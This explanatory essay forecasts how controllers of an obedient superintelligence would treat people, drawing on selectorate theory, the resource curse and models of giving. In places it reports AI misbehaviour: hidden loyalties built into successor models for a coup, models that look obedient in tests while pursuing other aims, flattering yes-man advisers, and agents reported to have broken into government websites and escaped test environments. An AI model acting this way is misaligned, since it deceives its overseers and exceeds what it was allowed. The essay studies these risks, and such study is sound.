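# Predicting from human motives how controllers of superintelligence would use it

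## What is being predicted, and about whom

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to. There is a small literature on what would follow if they succeeded and the AI did as its owners wished. The question here is how those owners would use it.

Whether a forecaster has to study people or the AI depends on how the AI is designed. An obedient AI does whatever its controllers intend. Its controllers are the people or bodies whose instructions it follows. It would run a vaccination campaign or a purge with equal skill, depending on who gave the order, so a forecaster has to study the controllers. Designers could instead try to build an AI that acts on its own moral values and refuses orders that conflict with them. A forecaster would then have to study the AI.

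Forecasters usually begin with what the controllers want. Self-interest is concern for one's own wealth, safety, status and pleasure. Altruism is concern, however weak, for others' welfare for its own sake. Group loyalty means giving more weight to members of one's own nation, party, faith, company or family than to outsiders. Some people also have pronounced forms of what psychologists call malevolent traits: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism. Psychologists measure these traits by degree instead of sorting people into types. Almost everyone has a mixture of motives. Forecasters disagree about the proportions, and about whether those proportions would stay the same in someone nobody could stop.

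### Who the controllers might be

The usual candidates for controlling superintelligence are the head of an AI company, a head of state, a group of military officers, a committee, and an international body created by treaty. Rose Hadshar, who studies power concentration at the research organisation Forethought, sketched for the careers charity 80,000 Hours how the first two might take control. A chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, then sell those successors to the government and the army. A head of state could insist that the systems replacing civil servants and soldiers answer to the president personally instead of to the constitution. Either would be an AI-enabled coup, meaning an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Hadshar also worries about a slower route without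 a coup, in which elections continue but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. As for military officers, Hadshar notes that a single battalion has sometimes been enough to take over a country.

The forecast depends on who controls the superintelligence. Evidence about how individuals behave applies fairly directly to a chief executive or a president ruling alone. A committee's conduct also depends on its voting rules and on who can expel whom, and an international body would probably be divided by its member states' existing disputes.

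As of December 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies are closest to controlling superintelligence, and the US president is close enough to interfere. Company heads still set much of the pace of development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, postponed training the company's next Claude model from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve its successors (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). He has also named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres, train the models and can influence many millions of users (Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). In July the Trump administration began to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models, though an official denied that the White House approves private releases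 (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, a repost of a CNBC report). On 29 September the companies' executives and the president signed a "morally binding" commitment to self-regulation, which provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*).

It can be hard to say who the controller is even within one company. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, while an independent trust elects a majority of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's stock-market filing of October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, they jointly have final control, and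 the trust has authority only as long as they choose not to overrule it.

### Two opposite forecasts

In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about how to make AI do what people want, and a writer who uses the name cousin_it published an exchange on the dangers of an AI that takes orders from one person or a few. They had argued about this before in comment threads. This time each drafted a statement, sent it privately to the other, and revised it to meet the other's points. They did this for about ten rounds over roughly a month, until both were willing to stop, and published the final statements still in disagreement. Nobody judged the result, but after so many rounds they should have weeded out the objections that either could easily answer, so the final statements are probably closer to the real disagreement than most debates get.

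cousin_it concluded that people living under an AI-assisted overlord would probably fare badly, because rulers have usually treated their subjects worse when their power was more absolute and less accountable. Given a choice between a few overlords with powerful AI and many people with AIs of their own, cousin_it prefers the second.

Herd concluded that one person with secure control of a superintelligence would probably bring about a good future, because most people wish others more good than ill and, Herd argues, secure power would make them better still. Letting only a few people control the strongest AI may therefore be the least bad practical option, and Herd thinks this is safer than spreading such AI widely.

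Both are ranking two outcomes they don't want. They would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence yet, or that any superintelligence act on human morality instead of taking orders.

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Herd (2026) also estimates a 90–99% chance of good to very good outcomes if one powerful person gains and keeps control, and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones. Herd acknowledges that these are guesses, and reports having spent limited time on the topic and found almost no other close analysis of it. The estimates deserve attention mainly because they commit Herd to a definite forecast.

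Herd and cousin_it disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Herd mostly asks where a single unrivalled ruler would end up after decades or centuries of reflection, and allows that the transition could be rough. cousin_it gives more thought to competition between several overlords, where the winners are likely to be those who spend least on ordinary people. Herd calls a future good if its inhabitants would approve of it and most thoughtful people alive now would also call it good. Herd grants that such a future might still be a moral tragedy compared with the best one a superintelligence could bring about.

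### Motives, incentives and constraints

Forecasters often confuse three explanations of what a powerful person does. Motives are what the person wants. Incentives are what the person stands to gain from an action, given those wants and the circumstances. Constraints are what other people can stop the person from doing. A minister may open a hospital because he cares about the sick, needs healthy workers to tax, or fears losing the next election, and an observer who sees only the hospital can't tell which.

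Herd and cousin_it both cite King Leopold II of Belgium, who treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo committed atrocities. cousin_it explains the contrast by constraints, since Leopold had far more power over the Congolese than over Belgians and so far less to hold him back. Herd points to an incentive, the rubber trade, which made cruelty profitable. The case does not show which explanation is right, because in the Congo the profits were high and the checks were weak at the same time. Leopold's general character was the same in both places, so it cannot explain the contrast on its own, but group loyalty might, since he may have cared more about Belgians.

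Motives still matter, however. A commenter on Herd's essay objected that a person who will do enormous harm for a modest profit has already shown how little they care about the victims. Without the profit, that person may do less harm, but could still do it on a whim. Herd replied that most people in power still have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough for a good future on average once they no longer gain from harming people. The objection concerns indifferent rulers, though, and Herd's reply works only if such rulers do no harm when they have nothing to gain from it.

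A superintelligence would weaken incentives and constraints while leaving motives in place. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that launching a coup, invading a country or running Amazon now requires the willing cooperation of a great many people, and that this limits what a leader can attempt. AI workers would remove that limit. Many incentives would also disappear if the ruler no longer needed human labour or feared revolt. Herd infers that such a ruler's treatment of subjects would be "wholly the result of their preferences". If so, motives would predict that ruler's conduct better than they have ever predicted conduct before. But the historical record covers only rulers who had to reckon with incentives and constraints, so it doesn't clearly show what their motives alone would have produced.

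A forecast from motives alone applies in full only to a controller with no rivals left. The world of 2026 is far from that condition. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. As long as controllers have rivals, their actions will still depend partly on what is advantageous and what others can stop.

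### Being useful and being cared about

A ruler may treat people well because they are useful or because the ruler cares about them. The two look the same for long periods, because a healthy and prosperous population also pays more tax. The difference appears when people stop being useful, which is what worries Hadshar about AI that can do all paid work. She told 80,000 Hours that people can withhold their labour and nobody can confiscate it, but a population living on state handouts could not threaten to strike. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, answered that wealthy democracies let retired and unemployed people vote, so usefulness cannot be the whole explanation. Hadshar accepted this but doubted that the values behind it are robust enough to rely on.

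Admiration falls awkwardly between the two. A ruler with every material need met may still want to be admired, and would need other people for that. Being generous to win admiration could do people a lot of good, but the generosity would last only as long as the ruler wanted admiration that people gave freely. Herd lists forced adulation among the risks but calls it unlikely, because praise loses much of its appeal when the ruler has compelled it.

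If a controller cares about other people even slightly, wealth makes it easier to act on that care, because each further dollar spent on one purpose adds less satisfaction than the one before. Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. The 1% argument builds on these diminishing returns, and holds that a tiny share of a superintelligence's output would be enough to make everyone rich. Returns diminish quickly for food and houses, but they may hardly diminish at all for someone who wants to outdo a rival.

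### The assumption of obedience

These forecasts assume that the AI obeys. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) sets two requirements for such an AI. It must follow the intent as well as the wording of its instructions in all situations, and it must give people an accurate account of its reasoning, actions and observations in as much detail as they want. Such an AI need not love humanity, and it could carry out harmful instructions.

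Barak believes that researchers can build such systems, and Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, thought it feasible to make an AI follow a particular person's intentions. Barak also argues that governments are unlikely to deploy an AI that would leak evidence of illegal spying, as a human employee might, or refuse an order to launch a nuclear weapon. Barak considers this obedience a danger because disobedient employees have protected the public in the past.

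AI may still disobey its controllers. Barak worries more about partial success than total failure, because developers could make AI reliable enough to deploy and discover the exceptions too late. A commenter on the essay thought a worse outcome was plausible, in which capable systems look obedient in every test while pursuing other aims. The events of 2026 show at least that developers have not yet made AI reliably obedient. Görgen recounts OpenAI's admission that its agents got into the websites of the US Commerce Department and the US securities regulator, and Gangwar mentions models that broke out of their test environments and hacked outside platforms.

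Some failures would upset a forecast from motives more than others. If the AI pursued aims of its own, the character of its controllers would hardly matter. In a milder failure, the controllers would still give the orders, but the AI would tell them what they liked to hear. cousin_it expects rulers to choose a yes-man AI on purpose, whereas Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter a ruler only on request. A ruler who spent years with such an adviser might come to want quite different things. The motives measured at the start would then be a poor guide to the later orders, even if the AI carried out every one.

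## The view that rulers neglect people they do not need

Some forecasters think they can predict how controllers would treat people by looking at what rulers need, without knowing much about the controllers' characters. They argue that governments and companies treat ordinary people well mainly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters, and would stop if AI could fill those roles.

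### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. They argue that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and other large organisations, have two reasons to look after people. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A state that depends on taxes gains when its citizens are healthy and skilled, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Companies that need scarce skills also look after the people who have them. Drago and Laine mention technology firms that do their programmers' laundry, which adds little to revenue but may keep someone from leaving for a competitor.

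AI that did every job better and more cheaply would remove the state's financial reason to look after its citizens. The state would collect its revenue from AI companies and from the owners of land, energy and data centres, and an educated population would add nothing to it. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of state revenue that comes from AI companies and their customers. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect governments to start losing interest in their citizens when the AI share gets closer to the oil shares.

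People would also lose their influence over who rules. Drago and Laine, like Hadshar, expect AI to free rulers from needing many people's cooperation. They add that such rulers could spot most plots early and defeat an uprising with cheap autonomous drones.

A common reply is that people will always want humans to do some work, such as teaching. Drago and Laine agree that most parents would want a human teacher, but somebody has to pay the teacher, and a state that no longer profits from educated citizens has no financial reason to fund schools. The economy would not need ordinary customers either, since the owners of AI, land and energy could trade with one another and spend the proceeds on colonising Mars or on their own pleasure.

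The "intelligence curse" is named after the resource curse, the claim that states living off oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens because they do not depend on them for revenue. The intelligence curse is the claim that AI able to replace human work would give states and companies the same reason to neglect people. Drago and Laine expect it to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and army. One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where almost three-quarters of the population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example is weak because untapped minerals bring in no revenue and the country's long wars may have contributed to its poverty.

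Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion about states without supposing that anyone intends it. They call the process gradual disempowerment. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented, and people's influence would decline as AI took over more of what they used to do. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes, such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for much of its work, those people would keep some leverage.

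David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He also sees a reason for governments to become more repressive. They can tolerate protests while most people have jobs to go to, but he thinks a state would collapse if 30% or 40% of its population had nothing to do but campaign for a larger allowance and were free to do so.

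Duvenaud is less sure that people would end up poor. He thinks most could live very comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grew, and he admits he has no decisive argument that humans couldn't keep a small share of its income forever. Drago and Laine also concede, in a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, that abundance could leave people alive and materially well off. But they argue that greed has no natural stopping point, and that people shouldn't trust an arrangement in which they have no power. So these writers predict that people will lose both their power and their living standards, but they are more confident about the loss of power.

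### Counting a ruler's backers

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow give a more exact version of the idea that rulers serve the people they need, called selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. This coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy, and perhaps a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

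A ruler can reward these backers with private goods, such as cash or government jobs, which go only to them, or with public goods, such as clinics and clean water, which benefit everyone. Suppose a network of clinics costs $1 billion and is worth $1,000 to each citizen. A backer would be equally content with the clinics or $1,000 in cash, so the ruler will choose whichever costs less.

| Winning coalition | Cost of $1,000 for each backer | Cost of clinics | Cheaper way to keep power |
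|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $5 billion | $1 billion | Clinics |
| 1 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | No difference |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $1 billion | Cash |
| 100 | $100,000 | $1 billion | Cash |
| 0 | $0 | $1 billion | Neither is necessary |

The number of citizens does not affect the ruler's choice. In a country of 50 million people, the clinics would be worth $50 billion in total, fifty times what they cost. Even a ruler who disliked nobody would give cash to 10,000 backers instead, because that buys the same loyalty for a hundredth of the price.

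Rulers can also pay their backers less when many other people could replace them. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models a challenger who can make generous offers to the ruler's backers but cannot credibly promise to keep them on after winning. If the coalition has 10,000 places and 10 million people are eligible, a backer who defects has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lasting place under the new leader. Few would risk a secure income for that, so the sitting ruler can pay less than the challenger offers.

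The clinics might also pay for themselves, because healthy people produce more and pay more tax. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith allow for this. In their model the money a ruler has left after paying for public and private goods is

*R* + *N r f(g)* − *p g* − *W z*

Here *R* is income that does not depend on citizens' work, such as oil money or foreign aid. *N* is the number of taxpayers, *r* the tax rate, and *f(g)* what each taxpayer produces when the state provides an amount *g* of public goods at price *p*. *W* is the size of the winning coalition and *z* the payment to each member. If the clinics made each of 50 million people healthy enough to pay an extra $20 in tax, they would bring in $1 billion, and a ruler would have reason to build them even with no backers to please.

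AI would change most of these quantities. *R* would become very large, because AI would produce the income. The tax term would shrink almost to nothing, so the clinics would no longer pay for themselves. *W* would fall as AI replaced the soldiers, police and officials who could bring the ruler down by refusing to cooperate. The ruler could buy the loyalty of 100 remaining backers for $100,000, or keep everything if no backers were needed.

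The coalition might never shrink to zero, since somebody may have to maintain the data centres or supply the chips, but that would help few people. A ruler who depended on a dozen engineers would have good reason to make them very rich but, in the model, no reason to build public clinics.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

No ruler has yet governed without needing people, so the nearest available test is states funded by natural resources. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) begins with two of them, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources from 1995 to 2014, after extraction costs. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when each came under an autocrat who ruled for decades.

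In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years. Eibl and Hertog use slightly different names for the two measures, so they may not match exactly, but a difference in definition could not explain such a large gap. President Teodoro Obiang's small entourage keeps Equatorial Guinea's oil wealth, and most people remain in abject poverty. Rulers whose income does not depend on citizens can evidently either neglect them or provide generous public services.

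Eibl and Hertog used British diplomatic records to find out why Oman's government became generous. Oil alone had not made it generous. Sultan Said, who ruled when the country struck oil in the 1960s, refused to spend the money on his subjects. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schooling led to rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

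The rebellion began anyway, in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. In 1968 it became openly Marxist and set out to take the whole country. By 1970 a separate group was mounting attacks in northern cities. Said's son Qaboos and his British backers overthrew Said that July, convinced that only development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil income grew fast enough for Qaboos to pay for both the schools and a larger army, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

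This only partly fits the claim that rulers look after people when they have to. Said faced the same rebellion as his son Qaboos and had the same oil, but he refused to change course, even though he lost the throne as a result. Oman's policy changed because a ruler who saw the danger replaced one who ignored it. Need may often change policy this way, through the removal of rulers who misjudge it, and a controller whom nobody could remove would not face that pressure. It is also unclear from the records what motivated Qaboos. On taking power he expressed anger that his father had not used the country's wealth for its people, while in private he stressed stability, and he may well have meant both.

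Eibl and Hertog then tested the pattern worldwide. They compared each oil-rich country where a serious movement had tried to take over the central government with a statistical stand-in built from countries that had faced no such threat. Over the following fifteen years, secondary-school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher in the threatened countries, and access to health care became more equal. Threatened countries without oil showed no such improvement, presumably because they could not afford it. The pattern held for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, and separatist movements had no consistent effect. The enrolment result rests on only nine countries.

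Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had found nearly the opposite in 2008. In their tests, governments with oil money or foreign aid responded to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, whereas governments that relied on taxes provided more public goods and moved towards democracy. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith were particularly interested in free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly, which help people organise a revolt, while Eibl and Hertog measured schooling and health. A ruler who fears revolt and has plenty of money can expand health care while restricting the press, and Eibl and Hertog did find that repression increased alongside welfare.

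Drago and Laine know the Omani case and doubt that it offers much hope. They argue that rulers who make concessions out of fear can take them back, and that rulers with AI would have much less to fear. Oman's rulers did not take theirs back after 1976, as the mortality figures for 2010 show. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to last once it exists, partly because cutting it gives opponents a cause to unite around. But this restraint still depends on fear, and it would not hold back a ruler who could stop any protest before it started.

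### Norway and other democracies with oil

Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It put its oil income into a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it has one of the highest living standards in the world. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, on why other countries might find this hard to copy. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, sound courts and an active press, long before anyone found oil there.

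Norway shows that an established democracy can receive an enormous income from outside the tax system and still share it. This is consistent with selectorate theory, because a Norwegian government needs many votes. But about 70% of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the country needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and oil platforms. The politicians who set up the fund always needed the public, so Norway does not show how they would have behaved otherwise.

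Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, looked for a similar pattern in twelve countries. They estimated how democratic each country would have been without its oil discoveries, using a weighted average of countries that had resembled it beforehand but had no comparable discoveries. On average, the oil countries ended up 8% less democratic than these estimates. Democracy was not significantly harmed in India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, or in Gabon, thanks to a period of political reform. The other nine countries ended up less democratic than estimated.

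Drago and Laine cite this study as evidence of what happens after a country discovers oil, but Masi and Ricciuti mainly studied the peak of discoveries, after which a country finds new oilfields at a declining rate. They argue that incumbents who see the supply running down shut out rivals to keep what remains. This mechanism differs from that of a ruler who no longer needs taxpayers, and it may not carry over to AI, which does not run out. The finding about established democracies is more relevant, although it is based on only two countries.

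Better evidence on dependence comes from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* followed 36 countries before and after their output peaked. Fifteen years after the peak, their average democracy score was about nine percentage points higher than the earlier trend predicted. We would expect this rise if oil income lets governments ignore their citizens, because governments have to go back to taxing people when that income falls.

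### The dispute over the resource curse

Some political scientists doubt that there is a resource curse. A country may be both dependent on oil and undemocratic because of something else in its history, such as a weak state that never developed other industries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by tracking individual countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic, or to democratise less fully, as their reliance on natural resources grew.

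Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right, because oil made no clear difference until the 1970s but has made a large one since about 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at nearly identical rates. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. When only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person counted as oil producers, the others were five times as likely to become democratic.

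Andersen and Ross argue that oil had little effect on the politics of poorer countries while a few Western companies took most of the profit. That changed in the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Most of Haber and Menaldo's data came from before then, and for much of that period there was hardly any oil to study, since only four countries produced significant amounts as late as 1949. Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, and it fits the intelligence curse well, because the harm appeared when rulers gained an income that did not depend on their citizens. It also suggests that AI's effect on politics would depend heavily on whether governments or AI companies ended up with the profits.

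However, this dispute is about democracy, and a country can become less democratic while its people live longer. Brock Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that made their first major resource discoveries after 1950. Average income rose and stayed higher, education improved, and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions got worse. Many earlier studies had found that oil was bad for health and schooling. Eibl and Hertog point out that most of these studies compared oil states with other countries of similar income, which makes oil look worse than it is, because the oil states would have been much poorer without it. The few studies that avoid this mistake tend to find that resources improve people's lives.

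On balance, the record of oil states supports the forecast that people will lose power much more than it supports the forecast that they will become destitute. Duvenaud expects something similar in the early decades of advanced AI. The record should not be very reassuring, though, because rulers of oil states still needed their people somewhat, and some spent oil money on them out of fear.

### Is it the coalition or democracy?

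Selectorate theory has its own statistical problem. People in democracies are usually healthier and better educated, but democracies also have large winning coalitions. To show that coalition size explains these outcomes, a researcher has to separate its effect from those of democracy's other features, such as free elections, a free press and voters' expectations. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors believed they had done this in their 2003 book, using data on a wide range of outcomes.

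Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in the book's method. Its measure of coalition size was built from standard democracy scores, so the two were closely correlated. To control for democracy, the book used only the part of the democracy score that coalition size could not account for. This attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size, so its estimated effect was exactly the same as if democracy had been left out. When Clarke and Stone redid the calculations with the full democracy score, 28 of 70 published results were no longer statistically significant and another 5 significantly reversed direction. In the book, the largest coalitions were estimated to add about 13.5 years of life expectancy compared with the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this estimate was more than four times too high.

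In their reply, Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Smith accepted the criticism of the method but denied that it refuted the theory. They presented new tests in which coalition size still predicted who got public goods and who got private rewards. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also compared districts within one country. Districts where the president needed fewer backers received more maize vouchers and road construction, while districts where he needed more had better access to health care and electricity. All the districts share the same national constitution, so differences between democracies and dictatorships cannot explain the result. However, both researchers helped develop the theory they were testing, and distributing maize vouchers among districts is very different from ruling without anyone's help.

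The answer matters for AI because AI could shrink the coalition a ruler needs without abolishing elections. If governments provide public services such as clinics because they depend on large coalitions, a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or obedience might neglect them even though it still held votes. If they do so because of democracy, including the habits of officials and the expectations of voters, people might remain safe for as long as those habits lasted. After Clarke and Stone's correction, the evidence is too weak to choose between the two explanations with any confidence.

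### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, small groups of wealthy men in several Western countries agreed to share political power with millions of others. Historians and economists have long argued about why. If the elites acted from conviction, the intelligence curse looks less threatening, because that conviction could survive the arrival of AI.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites gave the poor the vote because they feared revolution. In their account, handouts alone would not have been enough, because the poor knew that the payments might stop when the danger passed. The vote made a promise of future payments believable, because the poor could use it to insist on them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that this leaves out a cheaper option, which is to buy off some of the poor and exclude the rest.

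In a 2015 study of England, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested whether fear of violence led voters to support parliamentary reform. Farm labourers had rioted across the countryside in the Swing riots, between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck found that constituencies with more riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. The new Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the following year. This is good evidence that the threat of violence influenced the small minority who could vote. But the Act mostly benefited middle-class men, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

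In a rival account from 2004, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico showed how an elite might extend the vote without fearing anyone. When few people can vote, politicians win by doing favours for particular supporters, and many members of the elite lose out. Favours become too expensive when there are many voters, so politicians have to compete by offering public services, which most of the elite may prefer. Lizzeri and Persico applied the idea to Victorian Britain, where crowded and unhealthy towns badly needed sewers and clean water. The reasoning resembles that of selectorate theory, except that the elite enlarges the coalition on purpose.

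None of these explanations relies on goodwill, and none would give a controller much reason to provide for people if AI did all the work. A controller with nothing to fear would not need to make believable promises. One who ruled alone would have no fellow elite members to outvote him in favour of better services, and could get clean water for himself without supplying a whole city. Acemoglu and Robinson's point about promises also implies that a government's promise today to support people whose work AI later replaces would be most reliable if those people gained some means of enforcing it while the government still needed them.

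These studies do not rule out sincere conviction as a cause, because they were designed to look for other causes. Fear and usefulness also may not fully explain why the vote spread to people who posed little danger.

### What rulers do with the money that is left

The evidence so far concerns what rulers do to stay in power. In selectorate theory, rulers can spend any money they don't need for that purpose as they like. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that rulers want as much of this money as possible, but their theory doesn't need to specify what rulers will buy with it. Personal taste matters in their model only when a ruler would be equally secure with several sets of backers, in which case he picks the people he likes best.

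This leaves out little for most real rulers, because they have to spend so much on staying in power. A controller who needed nobody could spend the state's whole income as they liked, so selectorate theory predicts least in the case where Herd expects preferences to decide everything.

Drago and Laine fill this gap by assuming that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart." That is a sensible working rule for a government that would fall behind its rivals or lose office if it spent money on people who could not help it. But for a ruler with no rivals, the assumption is a claim about character, which evidence about oil revenue and coalition size cannot establish.

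A little goodwill would change the result in the clinic example. Suppose the ruler has no backers to pay and gains nothing from healthier citizens, but values a dollar of benefit to any of them as much as two cents for himself. The clinics are worth $50 billion to the country's 50 million people, so they would be worth $1 billion to him, which is what they cost. He would build them if he valued his citizens' benefit slightly more than this, and keep the money if he valued it less. We can't tell from selectorate theory or the history of oil states how much goodwill to expect, and a ruler rich enough to have little use for another billion might build the clinics even if he valued a citizen's dollar at one cent or less.

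## The view that great wealth makes generosity cheap

Herd expects a controller of superintelligence to be so rich that even a little goodwill would be enough to help others a great deal. Most people care slightly about strangers, but money they give away can't go toward a bigger house or a safer retirement. A controller whose AI could build millions of houses would lose almost nothing by giving some away.

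Herd illustrates this with Russian nobles in the late period of serfdom, who lived off the forced labour of their serfs. Demanding less labour would have improved the serfs' lives while only slightly reducing the nobles' comfort, but the nobles mostly did not do it. Herd concludes that they cared a little about the serfs' welfare, and that a ruler with the same values would be generous once generosity required almost no sacrifice. However, people who refuse to make a small sacrifice to help others may not care about them at all. Herd also learned about the period entirely by asking two AI models, so the example works better as an illustration than as evidence.

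Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill generalize the argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They expect the people who make the big decisions after superintelligence to be millions or even billions of times richer than their counterparts today. Spending on self-interested wants usually has steeply diminishing returns. The returns to altruistic spending may diminish much more slowly, because the thousandth family that a donor lifts out of poverty gains as much as the first. Someone with both kinds of want spends on themselves first, but past a certain level of wealth, each extra dollar does more for their altruistic wants, so they give it away. If the fortune is large enough, nearly all of it goes to other people, however weak the owner's altruism.

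This reasoning implies that controllers would give away almost all their wealth, which is much more than Herd's forecast requires. The forecast would come true even if they gave away a tiny fraction.

### Three controllers with $100 trillion

Suppose a controller owns $100 trillion, about six times what all the world's billionaires own now. How much the controller gives away depends on how quickly they run out of things they want for themselves.

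Start with a controller whose wants do run out. Their satisfaction is

ln(*x*) + *y* / 1,000,000,000

where *x* is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and *y* the number they give away. The logarithm means that every doubling of their own spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds no more than going from $50,000 to $100,000. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds 1/*x*. A dollar that they give away always adds one billionth. The two are equal when *x* reaches $1 billion. The controller therefore keeps $1 billion and gives away the other $99.999 trillion, which comes to about $12,000 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people.

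With less than $1 billion, the same person would give nothing. A lifetime of stinginess would therefore be weak evidence of what they would do with $100 trillion. Even a much less altruistic controller would give most of the fortune away. If each dollar given added a thousand times less satisfaction, they would keep $1 trillion and give away the other 99%. They would keep everything only if each dollar given added 100,000 times less satisfaction.

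However, this controller's altruism is weak only per dollar. Under the formula, they get about 21 units of satisfaction from the billion dollars they keep and about 100,000 from what they give away. Nearly all their satisfaction therefore comes from giving, even if that wasn't true when they had less. This result assumes that the ten-trillionth dollar given pleases the giver as much as the first, and ordinary sympathy probably doesn't work that way.

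Now suppose a second controller's own wants never run out. Each dollar they spend on themselves adds one unit of satisfaction, and each dollar they give away adds 0.9. They value each dollar given to others far more than the first controller does, but they would give nothing even if they were a thousand times richer, because spending on themselves always adds slightly more.

A third controller gives away 1%, perhaps out of religious duty or because of an old promise. That is $1 trillion, or about $120 per person. If the controller's wealth grew a thousandfold, the same 1% would come to about $120,000 per person. Preferences can also lead to a nearly fixed share. Someone whose satisfaction is ln(*x*) + 0.01 ln(*y*) gets diminishing returns from both giving and spending, and at any level of wealth gives away $1 for every $100 they keep.

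| Controller | Amount given | Per person | Per person if wealth grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own wants run out | $99.999 trillion | $12,000 | $12 million |
| Own wants never run out | Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Gives a fixed 1% | $1 trillion | $120 | $120,000 |

Giving away a fixed 1% of a fortune makes the recipients rich only after enormous growth. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* works through a similar case, in which American billionaires spend 1% of their wealth on people abroad. It calculates that their wealth would have to double 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, before that 1% could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. If the economy doubled every six months, that would take eight years. People who had lost their jobs at the start would have to live on something else in the meantime.

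### Wants that may never run out

Returns diminish quickly for most of what the rich buy today, but that may be because of what is available to buy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 happy copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to themselves. Nobody can buy these things yet, but if superintelligence made them available, a controller who had seemed to have everything might want to spend the rest of their fortune on them.

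Rivalry has no natural limit either. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two owners competing over who has more galaxy-sized works of art. A controller with no rivals might lose interest in such contests, so rivalry matters most when there are several controllers.

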